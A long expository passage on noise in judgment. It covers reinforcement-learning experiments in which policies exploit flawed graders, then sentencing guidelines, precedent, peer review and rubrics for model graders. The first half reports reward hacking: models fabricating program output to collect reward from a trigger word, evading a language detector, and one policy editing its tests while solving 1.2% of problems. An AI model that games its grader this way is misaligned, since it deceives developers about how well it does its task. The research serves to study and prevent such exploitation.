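Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added systematic errors to a perfect checker to see how the errors affect training. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can always calculate the right answer, so the researchers could track both the reward a model earned and how often its answers were right. They trained two open models, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question.

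They distinguish four outcomes. In the ideal case, the checker makes no errors and accuracy rises normally. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the ideal run but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising well short of that level. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Error planted in the checker | Outcome | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
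|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delayed | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | Delayed | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that set out formulas in a common way | Delayed | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
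| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the ideal run after 500 steps, so "delayed" is too mild a description.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, so almost no right answer passed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive text that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

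When the checker accepted near misses, nearly all of the policy's answers passed by about step 50, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right value. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided checker, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the policy towards answers that are consistently too high or too low. The starting error rate is also a poor guide to collapse, because training could collapse even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at first. In those cases J started close to 1, and random errors would hardly have slowed learning. Unlike random errors, whose rate stays the same throughout training, systematic errors can become more frequent as the policy changes its answers.

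### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", they learned to write a short program and make up its output. For the sum above, the right answer is 79.637, but the model reported −33.054. The checker gave such answers full reward, so training reinforced the invented results.

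The two words also harmed Qwen in different ways. After training with "Certainly", Qwen got at least one of 16 attempts right on 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% after training with a perfect checker. It could still solve nearly all the same problems, but less reliably. After training with "python", the figure was 4.0%, down from 86.2% before any training.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger *t*, it is

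C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the answers y that contain t

where A\*(y) is the advantage that answer *y* would have if the grades were perfect. Suppose one of four answers is right, so that its advantage is 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. A phrase that appears in the right answer and in one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.58. A phrase that appears only in wrong answers has −0.58. A positive value means that answers containing the phrase are better than average.

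How often the trigger appears before training also matters. To test both factors, the researchers trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Each phrase initially appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers. Four of them illustrate the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
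| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with right answers. The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but "Let me verify" was rare enough to die out as the model improved, while "Reason step by" was common enough to take over. The model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The trend was less consistent for single words, so the method would not have predicted every collapse.

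### An error that occurs only half the time

In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers containing the trigger word, "python", only some of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and accuracy rose almost as fast as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be the reason, because conditional advantage depends on perfect grades and stays the same however often the planted error occurs.

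A rough calculation suggests a better explanation. Suppose that answers containing "python" are always wrong. If the checker accepts half of them, they earn an average reward of 0.5, which is more than ordinary answers earn when the model's accuracy is 20%. Once accuracy passes 50%, ordinary answers earn more, so training makes the word rarer. If the checker accepts all answers containing "python", ordinary answers can never earn more.

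The calculation also fits the runs at 80%. A checker that always accepts the word gives the same reward to right and wrong answers that contain it. At 80%, right answers with the word still pass more often than wrong ones, so training still weakly favours correct arithmetic. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

Inconsistent verdicts can therefore stop a policy from learning one of the grader's biases. They do this by lowering the average reward, so a checker that gave every such answer exactly half a reward should be just as safe. This protection is not general, since training with "Certainly" and with near misses improved only gradually as the checker accepted them less often.

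Removing the scatter by taking a majority vote could even make exploitation easier. If a grader accepts a worthless answer in 80% of single runs, the majority of 11 independent runs will accept it 99% of the time. If the grader accepts it in 30% of single runs, the majority will accept it 8% of the time. Voting makes an error rarer if it occurs in fewer than half of runs and more common if it occurs in more than half. Egashira and colleagues did not test voting, so these figures are calculations rather than experimental results.

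All these experiments use one task, with errors simple enough to plant by hand. The main results held with two other training methods, three random seeds and a larger model, OLMo3 32B. They changed more when the researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect, and accepting near misses usually made it collapse rather than plateau.

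### Which error a policy finds first

A policy can exploit only errors it happens to trigger. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this to predict which of a grader's errors a policy will exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths questions with seven model graders, most of which accepted some kinds of worthless answer. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each kind and how often each grader accepted it. They call the product of these two rates the exposure.

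Suppose 3% of the policy's answers are of one worthless kind, and the grader accepts 60% of them. A training step with 256 answers will then reward about 4.6 answers of that kind on average. If another worthless kind makes up 1% of answers and the grader accepts 90% of them, each step will reward about 2.3. The policy should therefore learn to produce the first kind sooner, even though the grader accepts a larger share of the second.

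Without intervention, the policy wrote worthless answers only 19 times in 174,760, and it did not exploit the grader in any of the three control runs. For the other 33 main runs, Lyu and colleagues mixed known amounts of these answers into earlier training data. The policy exploited the grader in 12 of these runs, and each time it started with the kind of worthless answer that had the highest exposure. The kind that the grader accepted most often came first in only six of the 12, and the kind that the policy wrote most often came first in two.

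All 12 runs used hard questions, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. If a worthless answer is the only one of eight to pass, its advantage is 2.47 by Lyu and colleagues' formula, which divides by a slightly larger standard deviation than the earlier examples do. On an easy question where six of the eight answers pass, a worthless answer that passes has an advantage of only 0.54. A policy is therefore most likely to learn to exploit a grader on questions it can rarely solve.

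Exposure predicts only the first error that a policy exploits. In three of four follow-up runs, the policy later switched to a kind of answer that the grader accepted more often. Once most answers in a group exploit the first error, only a kind of answer with a higher pass rate can beat the group's average. The added doses also made exploitation much more likely than in ordinary training, so 12 runs in 33 is not an estimate of how often it happens there.

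### Graders with errors of their own

Model graders already make enough errors that researchers don't need to plant any. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions with a rule-based checker and a small model grader. The grader rechecked answers that the rules had rejected, which was useful because the rules wrongly rejected about 14% of correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six maths tests peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone.

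Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the grader to make it more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But the policy trained with this grader peaked at only 55.6%. Its reward kept rising while the quality of its answers, as measured by GPT-4o, fell. Gupta and Joshi put the start of this divergence at about step 450.

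A grader that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can still be a worse source of rewards. Lyu and colleagues compared the same two graders and found that, on hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned one in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned grader was more accurate on ordinary answers, but it also accepted worthless ones more often.

The evidence that true quality declined comes from GPT-4o's grades, which agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 answers (a kappa of 0.93). But those were ordinary answers, and a policy trained to exploit one grader may also get undeservedly high grades from another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies learned answers that also got inflated grades from the stronger grader used to measure true quality. A study with this problem would understate the decline.

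Their survey describes several other cases. In one, 94% of a policy's outputs ended up as the same stock phrase, which the grader accepted as an answer. Another policy's accuracy on school maths fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when its reward came from a model that scores reasoning steps. With a weak grader of medical answers, the share of new rubric credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%, but there was no such trend with a strong grader.

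Chance also affects the outcome. One study trained the same policy against the same grader ten times, changing only the random seed, and five of the runs collapsed. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe. The research also covers a narrow set of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Lenient tests that did little harm

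Some systematic errors inflate the reward without making the policy much worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a small Qwen model on 250 programming tasks under two conditions. The reward came from the usual tests, about three per task, in one condition and from a stricter set of about 105 per task in the other. The study was preregistered, so its main comparison and thresholds were fixed before the results existed.

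The lenient tests raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new problems, policies trained with the strict tests were only 0.2 points ahead on average over five seeds. The upper limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin the study had set in advance.

The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and the lenient tests failed to penalise them, so the policies had not learned to write wrong programs that pass. Runs twice as long with two other models also showed no growth in these errors, although a modest increase could have gone undetected in one of them.

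A likely reason is that each gap in the tests belongs to a single task. A wrong program that passes through one gap earns nothing on other tasks, whereas "python" earned a reward on every sum. The study covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find a method that works across tasks, such as editing the tests if it has access to them. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy with that access came to exploit it in 99.9% of its attempts while solving 1.2% of the problems.

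### Correcting a policy with audited answers

If a developer has a slow but reliable checker, one remedy is to use it for some of the training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker once every ten steps in the arithmetic experiments, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. They had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

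*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a method needs some outside information about correctness to reliably make wrong answers rarer without also making right ones rarer. Suppose a grader accepts two answers, X and Y, and only one of them is right. Whichever it is, the grader gives the same rewards and the policy receives the same updates. A method that relies only on the training record therefore acts the same way in both cases, so if it makes the wrong answer rarer in one case, it makes the right answer rarer in the other. The proof doesn't apply to a developer who knows more about the task, such as that every correct answer must contain a number.

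Moya and colleagues get this information from audits, in which someone checks whether accepted answers are really right. Ordinary training changes the policy's parameters in the direction *g* that raises the acceptance rate fastest. The audits provide an estimate of *h*, the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. The correction moves the policy against *h*, after removing the part of *h* that points along *g*:

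update = g − λ [h − ((h · g) / (g · g)) g]

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Because the bracket has no component along *g*, the correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment. If the grader accepts every right answer, any probability the correction takes from accepted wrong answers must therefore go to right answers.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. Its task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each question came with a hint that had the last two digits right and others wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test questions, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2%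 when they audited a random quarter.

The mathematical guarantee requires a correction strong enough to outweigh the rewards' pull towards accepted errors. The audits must cover all the policy's errors, or at least produce a correction that points in a similar direction to one from a full audit, and this must remain true as the policy changes. The proof also assumes exact gradients, a grader that never rejects a right answer, and correct audit labels. Random audits can stand in for a full audit if the developer weights each error found by one divided by its chance of being audited. For example, an error with a one-in-four chance gets a weight of four. With few audits, however, these large weights make the estimate erratic.

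Auditing a quarter of accepted answers is also a lot of work. A run with 200,000 grades, such as those by Plesner and colleagues, could require nearly 50,000 audits. A program can supply the labels when the task is to replace digits, but people would have to audit summaries or legal essays, and their errors would affect the policy. For the Thai bar-exam answer that got marks of 1, 7 and 8, someone would first have to decide which examiner was right.

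## Do precedent and guidelines make human judges agree more?

The Thai Bar Council could end the dispute over that essay by ruling how many marks all examiners must deduct for a missing provision. Legal systems have several similar ways to tie a judge's decision to something other than the judge's own views.

A binding precedent is an earlier ruling that a judge must follow. Rulings from a higher court bind the courts below it, while a ruling from a court of the same rank may be only persuasive. Precedent settles one question of law at a time, so it should reduce noise in later cases that raise the same question, but it seldom determines how many months a robber should serve. Numerical guidelines do, by listing the relevant facts and giving each a fixed weight. This should reduce level noise, because all judges start from the same number, and pattern noise, because they can no longer choose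 their own weights. Advisory guidelines use similar numbers, but judges may reject them. In peer review, colleagues look at the same case and discuss their differences, which may bring their later decisions closer together.

### A grid with 258 boxes

The US federal courts offer the best test of guidelines. They had no sentencing guidelines before November 1987, binding ones from then until January 2005, and advisory ones since. The guidelines set out sentence ranges in a grid, with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's criminal record. A kidnapper with no record starts on row 32, where the range is 121 to 151 months. A guilty plea usually moves him to row 29, where the range is 87 to 108 months. The top of a range can exceed the bottom by up to 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

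Judges kept some freedom even under the binding guidelines. They could sentence outside the guideline range if a case was unusual, or if the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped convict someone else. By the mid-1990s, judges left the range for one of these reasons in about 30% of cases.

Anderson and colleagues compared judges before and after the change, using 77,201 cases from 26 courthouses that assigned cases at random. In 1986–87, the raw averages of two judges in the same courthouse differed by about 31% of the average sentence, partly by chance. In a simulation where all judges were equally severe, chance alone produced a gap of about 24%. The squares of the real and chance gaps add up to roughly the square of the raw gap, so the real gap was about √(31² − 24²), or just under 20%. The researchers corrected for chance more carefully in their own model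 and estimated the gap at 17%.

That gap fell to 11% in 1988–93. The drop of six percentage points has a standard error of about two, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap shrank by about a third as a share of the average sentence but only by a fifth in months, from 4.9 to 3.9, because the average sentence rose from 29 to 35 months.

Changes in the judges or in the mix of crimes do not explain the result. When Anderson and colleagues followed the same judges before and after the change, the gap fell from 16–18% to 8–13%, and adjusting for types of offence made little difference. But their most cautious comparison, which leaves out 1988 as a year of transition, shows a fall of only about three points, which could be due to chance.

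It is harder to show that the guidelines caused the fall. The gap had already narrowed in 1988 and 1989, when about half the cases filed still fell outside the guidelines because they involved crimes committed before the guidelines took effect. Congress had introduced severe mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. Before 1987, parole boards used their own grid to decide when prisoners were released, so the gap in time served may have been smaller than the gap in sentences. In that case, the guidelines would have improved consistency less than it appears from sentences alone.

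Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, similarly found that the guidelines had "modest but meaningful" success in reducing differences between judges. The effect varied by offence and city, and regional differences in drug sentences may have grown. A working paper by Yang (2013), *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, quotes their main result, that the judge accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. The shares are small because differences between crimes account for most of the variation. Measured in standard deviations (the square roots of these shares), the spread between judges fell from about 15% to 11% of the spread between all sentences.

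An earlier analysis of three districts by Joel Waldfogel, however, found that gaps between judges grew in two of them. Anderson and colleagues note that his analysis gave no margins of error, and that only three of the 13 districts covered by earlier studies seemed to have assigned cases at random throughout. The evidence suggests that level noise fell moderately, and that both the guidelines and the mandatory minimums contributed.

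### What happened when the guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts no jury had found. It made the guidelines advisory. In *Gall* and *Kimbrough* (2007), the Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges and allowed those judges to reject a guideline because they disagreed with its policy.

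In 2010, Ryan Scott took the first detailed look at the effects, studying ten judges in Boston. According to Yang, the judge's effect on sentence length nearly doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the more lenient and the more severe judges came to differ by over two years on average. Some judges continued to go below the guideline range about 16% of the time, while others used their new freedom to do so as much as 53% of the time. An advisory guideline can thus create a new source of noise, since judges may disagree about how much weight to give it.

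A national study found much the same as the study of ten judges in one courthouse. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that disparities had doubled. The working paper, which used a larger sample, found that a judge one standard deviation more severe than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions.

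These figures can be roughly compared with the earlier ones because, if judges' averages follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. The table also uses the version of the 1999 results that leaves out acquittals and dismissals, which is closer to Yang's data on sentenced offenders.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Average gap between two judges |
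|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | None | 5.7 months |
| 1988–93 | Binding | 4.4 months |
| 2000 to *Booker* | Binding | 2.9 months |
| After *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | Advisory | 6.0 months |

Measured in months, the gap seems to have returned to about where it was before the guidelines. But the two studies used different courthouses and methods, and sentences had grown longer, so six months was probably a smaller share of the average sentence than in 1987. The rise within Yang's data is more reliable than this comparison, and it fits the Sentencing Commission's finding that the gap between a city's most severe and most lenient judges kept widening after *Booker*.

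The gap may widen further as judges retire. Judges appointed after *Booker* were more likely to sentence outside the guideline range than colleagues who had worked under the binding system. Those colleagues may have become used to the guideline numbers, and the advisory guidelines may have less influence once they have retired. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, only 3% of federal trial judges preferred the binding guidelines, while 75% preferred the advisory ones.

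### Discretion moves to the prosecutor

A sentencing guideline limits only the judge who applies it. When the sentence depends on the charge and the amount of drugs, the people who determine those gain influence over it. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, one prosecutor picks a charge with a ten-year minimum where another would pick one leading to five years. An undercover agent can also affect the sentence by choosing how much of a drug to ask a suspect to sell. In 1994, 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania ended in a lower sentence because the prosecutor requested one for a defendant who had helped the prosecution. Judges could offset such differences before the guidelines took away much of that power.

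Studies that compare judges miss this problem because random assignment spreads prosecutors evenly across judges. Differences between judges could disappear while differences between prosecutors grew. Nobody has measured both together for the years around 1987, so it is uncertain whether total noise fell.

Yang found that after 2005, prosecutors also appeared to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge. If prosecutors chose the minimums before knowing who had the case, the minimums should narrow the gaps between judges. Yet leaving out the cases with mandatory minimums cut the measured disparities by almost half. Part of that drop may simply reflect the long sentences in these cases, which contribute heavily to any gap measured in months. Even so, some of the measured disparity between judges probably comes from prosecutors who adjust their charges to the judge.

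### The same divorce, with and without a guideline

All these American results concern judges' averages, which reveal little about pattern noise. Guidelines could have increased agreement about individual offenders by much more than the averages show. Or they could have brought the averages closer together while judges still disagreed about which cases deserved an exception. Hofer and colleagues call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg". To measure the disagreement that averages miss, researchers need a noise audit in which only some participants have a guideline.

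Bourreau-Dubois, Doriat-Duban and colleagues ran such an experiment on child support in France, reported in *Do sentencing guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?* (2021). France's Ministry of Justice had introduced an advisory guideline in 2010 that bases payments on the parents' incomes, the number of children and where the children live. The team asked 312 trainee judges to set payments in 48 fictional divorces. About half had the guideline, and the others did not know that the experiment involved guidelines.

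| | Without the guideline | With the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly payment | €146.60 | €150.30 |
| Variance between trainees on the same case | 1,048 | 817 |
| Variance between cases | 1,224 | 1,681 |
| Total variance | 2,272 | 2,498 |

Noise, shown in the second row, fell by 22%, which means that the typical distance from the average payment in a case shrank from about €32 to €29. This measure combines level, pattern and occasion noise, so the result doesn't depend on averages the way the American ones do. The reduction is modest, as one might expect when people are free to ignore the guideline.

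The third row, calculated by subtraction, shows that payments also varied more from case to case with the guideline. For example, trainees who had the guideline responded more strongly to the parents' incomes. Differences between the cases accounted for 54% of the total variance without the guideline and 67% with it. The French guideline made the trainees agree more and distinguish more sharply between families, whereas critics of the American guidelines complain that those treat different offenders too much alike.

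With the guideline, disagreement fell in 35 of the 48 cases and rose in 13. It rose most in a case where the father earned €1,900 a month and the mother earned €1,000 but asked for only €150. French law normally forbids a judge to award more than the parent requests, but the guideline recommended more. Nearly all the trainees stayed at or below €150 without the guideline, while some exceeded the legal limit with it. Across all 48 cases, the guideline raised the share of awards above the mother's request from 3% to 9%. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues (2023), in *Do child support guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?*, attribute the extra disagreement to a conflict between two norms that different people resolve differently.

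The evidence supports only half of this explanation. The same conflict should have increased disagreement when the guideline recommended less than the father had offered, but it did not. The experiment also used trainees who read a few facts and did not meet the parents. The researchers divided them by existing training groups rather than at random, although the groups were similar in age and background. A judge with years of experience and established habits might pay less attention to the guideline.

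### A precedent in the laboratory

Lawyers usually assume that precedent makes decisions more uniform, but few researchers have tested this directly. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States up to 55 minutes to decide a criminal appeal from an international court and set a prison sentence. They randomly assigned each judge an earlier decision that went against the defendant, favoured him or favoured him strongly. They also varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether they showed the judge a short, medium or long prison sentence as an anchor.

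The precedent had a barely detectable effect. The judges' use of documents and their written reasons differed between countries, but not between common-law countries, which emphasise precedent, and countries that rely mainly on a written code. If the judges were divided equally among the three precedents, each group had about 100 judges. A difference of around 14 percentage points between two such groups on a yes-or-no decision would be unlikely to arise by chance. The study could therefore have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

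This result is weaker evidence against precedent than it first appears. The earlier decision was horizontal, meaning that it came from a court of the same rank. Such a decision has less authority than a higher court's ruling, and the experiment didn't test what judges do when a higher court can reverse them. The law was also foreign to most of the participants, and they faced no professional consequences. In the earlier experiment on precedent and sympathy, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), the precedent was also weak, by the paper's own description. That experiment's most troubling finding was that judges discussed the precedent in their written reasons although it had no detectable effect on their decisions, so anyone relying on written opinions would overestimate the influence of precedent.

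Laboratory cases also leave out the disputes that precedent settles before a judge sees them. If a higher court has clearly ruled that a certain kind of contract is void, most lawyers will advise their clients not to sue over one. Precedent could create a lot of agreement this way even if it has little effect in the cases that still go to court, where it leaves room for argument.

*Trial by Internet*, a field experiment, found that information about earlier decisions influences working judges. Researchers wrote Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions and published a randomly chosen half. Courts then cited the decisions with published articles more often than the others. But judges can cite a case without following it, and the researchers did not measure whether judges agreed more. If many judges read the same article, any mistake in it could spread to all of them.

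### Asking a colleague

Judges can review each other's cases without first agreeing on a rule. In the 1970s, some federal judges in New York met two colleagues in a "sentencing council" before deciding on a sentence. If a judge adopted the average of three independent opinions, noise would fall by about 42%. But Anderson and colleagues point out that in the 1974 experiment with fifty judges, the sentences of judges with council experience were no closer to their colleagues' than those of the other judges. The judges in that experiment sentenced alone, so the result shows no clear lasting effect from the meetings, but a council may still have helped in the cases it discussed.

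The best experiment on peer review comes from restaurant inspection. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) reports the results of a trial that the legal scholar Daniel Ho ran with the health department in Seattle and King County. He randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to a programme of more than four months. Pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant together, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. The department used these differences to choose topics for weekly training and to write guidance on the items that caused the most trouble.

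The two inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when they looked at the same kitchen. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone. Those in the programme recorded 17% to 19% more violations, and the differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. If inspectors had previously missed violations, as seems likely, peer review reduced both bias and noise. The result shows that professionals can learn to agree more, but inspectors record physical facts against a checklist, whereas judges often disagree about what the law is for.

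A similar idea failed at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For years, staff lawyers checked a random sample of about 5% of draft decisions for errors before the board issued them. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho and three co-authors, 2019) compared the sampled cases with the rest and found that the checks did not appreciably reduce appeals, or the share of decisions that the court above overturned or sent back. Ho and his co-authors attribute this to the programme's design. The board reported its "accuracy rate" as a measure of performance, so it had a reason to count only the plainest errors, and reviewers passed many decisions that the court later found faulty.

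In Seattle, two people judged the same facts independently and had to explain their differences, while the board's reviewers began with someone else's finished draft. The board's staff also had an incentive to find few errors. The veterans' study did not measure how often judges would agree on the same claim, so it is more informative about accuracy than about noise. It is still good evidence that reviewing decisions does little if the reviewers accept nearly everything.

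### When courts copy a mistake

Methods that make judges agree can also make them agree on the wrong answer. The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modelled this risk in *Stampede to Judgment* (1999). Appeal courts in different parts of the United States don't bind one another, but each can treat the others' rulings as evidence of what the law means. A later court may then follow earlier rulings even when it would have decided differently on its own reading of the law. Its ruling makes the earlier ones look better supported, although it adds no new information.

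As a simplified example, suppose eleven courts consider the same question one after another, and each court's own reading has a 70% chance of being right. The first court follows its own reading, and so does the second, because one earlier ruling is no stronger than its own reading. If the first two agree, the third should follow them whatever its own reading is, since two readings outweigh one. All later courts face the same situation and do the same.

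The first two courts are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they split, their rulings cancel out, and the process starts again with the third court. The probability that the courts end up following a mistake is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%.

If the eleven courts ignored each other, each would be wrong 30% of the time. Copying nearly halves the chance that a later litigant gets a wrong ruling and removes most of the noise, but the errors that remain affect everyone. The majority view would be more reliable if the courts did not copy, because a majority of eleven independent courts would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

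The usual reply is that appeals and overruling correct such mistakes, since a higher court can reject a rule no matter how many lower courts have adopted it. Written opinions also help. The legal scholar Eric Talley argued in *Precedential Cascades* (1999) that courts see each other's reasons as well as the results, so a later court can notice that the third ruling merely repeated the first two. In the example, a court that knew this would count two independent readings instead of ten.

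But agreement also makes errors less likely to be corrected. The US Supreme Court hears only a small share of the cases brought to it and often chooses questions on which the appeal courts disagree. Eleven independent courts would split about 98% of the time, which would draw attention to the question. Courts that copy each other may never produce a visible conflict, and lawyers may stop bringing cases they expect to lose.

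The Supreme Court sometimes overrules the lower courts even when they agree. All eleven federal appeal courts that had considered the matter allowed investors to sue people who had helped someone else commit securities fraud. In 1994, the Supreme Court rejected these claims by five votes to four in *Central Bank of Denver*. The vote was close enough to leave doubt about whether the appeal courts or the Supreme Court had made the mistake. Overruling also creates inconsistency over time, since an investor could win a case against an accountant who had assisted in a fraud in 1993, but not an identical case in 1995.

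## Do precedents, fixed rubrics and panels make model graders agree more?

Developers can constrain a model grader more tightly than any legal system constrains a judge, because they control everything the grader reads. They can give it past decisions, a marking scheme, instructions on how to interpret a rule, or another grader's score. They can also run a grader several times or have several graders vote. These methods reduce different kinds of noise, and some increase agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

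### Deciding from past cases

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a precedent-based method they first released in 2023. A program retrieves the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or as not applicable. The precedents' decisions determine the new decision, so whoever selects the precedents cannot overrule them.

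The first task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The second was to rate how toxic a post is, from 1 to 5, as two groups would: people who had seen abuse online, and people who had also been its targets. The correct answers were the communities' own decisions and the groups' own ratings.

In four of the five groups, models were right 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more often with past cases than with written guidelines. In the fifth, a Reddit community that discusses whether people have behaved badly, the gain was 10.6 points and could be due to chance. People using past cases gained 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four groups.

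Most of the benefit for people depended on making the precedents binding. Participants also decided freely after reading the past cases, and in the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made from guidelines. This fits the experiment in which judges discussed a precedent in their reasons but showed no sign of following it. Chen and Zhang could not run the free version with models because the 15 cases did not fit into one prompt. Newer models can read far more text at once, so the result for people may not hold for those models.

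The study measured accuracy, not agreement between graders, but accurate graders must often agree on a yes-or-no question. Two graders that are each right 60% of the time must agree on at least 20% of cases, and two that are each right 85% of the time must agree on at least 70%. Binding precedents should reduce both level and pattern noise, since different graders would base their decisions on the same stored cases.

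Some pattern noise can return at the selection step, because two models may pick different precedents. The prompt also shows how each past case ended, so a model could accept a case because of its outcome. Part of the gain probably comes from information rather than consistency, since past decisions reveal community habits that the guidelines leave out. The method treats those decisions as correct, so it would reproduce any mistakes in them.

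### Fixed marking schemes

A marking scheme fixes what counts and how much, so it should reduce pattern noise as sentencing guidelines do. The clearest evidence comes from the Thai bar-exam study, in which three models agreed much less without the marking regulation or the official solution.

Other studies compared model graders with people instead of with each other. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a set of German public-law exam cases, reviews several. In one, scores for legal answers correlated with expert judgment at 0.78 when based on separate criteria taken from a model answer, and at 0.35 when given as a single overall score. In another, on the Greek bar exam, rubrics tied to particular passages of the answer brought a model grader closer to human markers.

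A scheme only helps with the questions it covers. The Thai regulation gave no rule for a missing provision, and there the examiners split.

### Telling graders how to read a rule

Many developers grade answers against short written principles. Anthropic published such a list for its Claude models in 2023 and called it a constitution. He, Nadeem and colleagues turned 56 of these principles into rules in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and asked five open models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with them.

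They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the graders say that a reply complies, the entropy of their verdicts is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the graders are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. For a panel of five, it is 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

Without guidance on how to interpret the rules, the panel split on 20 of the 56 in more than half of the conversations tested, and on two of them in more than 85%. One of those two required replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

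He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told all the graders to use the same reading, trying 12 readings based on methods courts use to interpret statutes. The narrow reading keeps to the rule's wording, the broad one looks to its purpose, and the other ten follow more specific conventions. Across 5,000 conversations, entropy for each of the five rules was highest or nearly the highest when graders received no such instruction.

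Many of the readings reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit. According to He and colleagues, ruling out some readings can never increase entropy as long as the models follow instructions. That is true if only one reading remains and every model applies it identically, but not in general. For example, if 10 of 12 readings approve a reply and two reject it, the entropy is 0.65. Keeping only one reading from each side raises it to 1.

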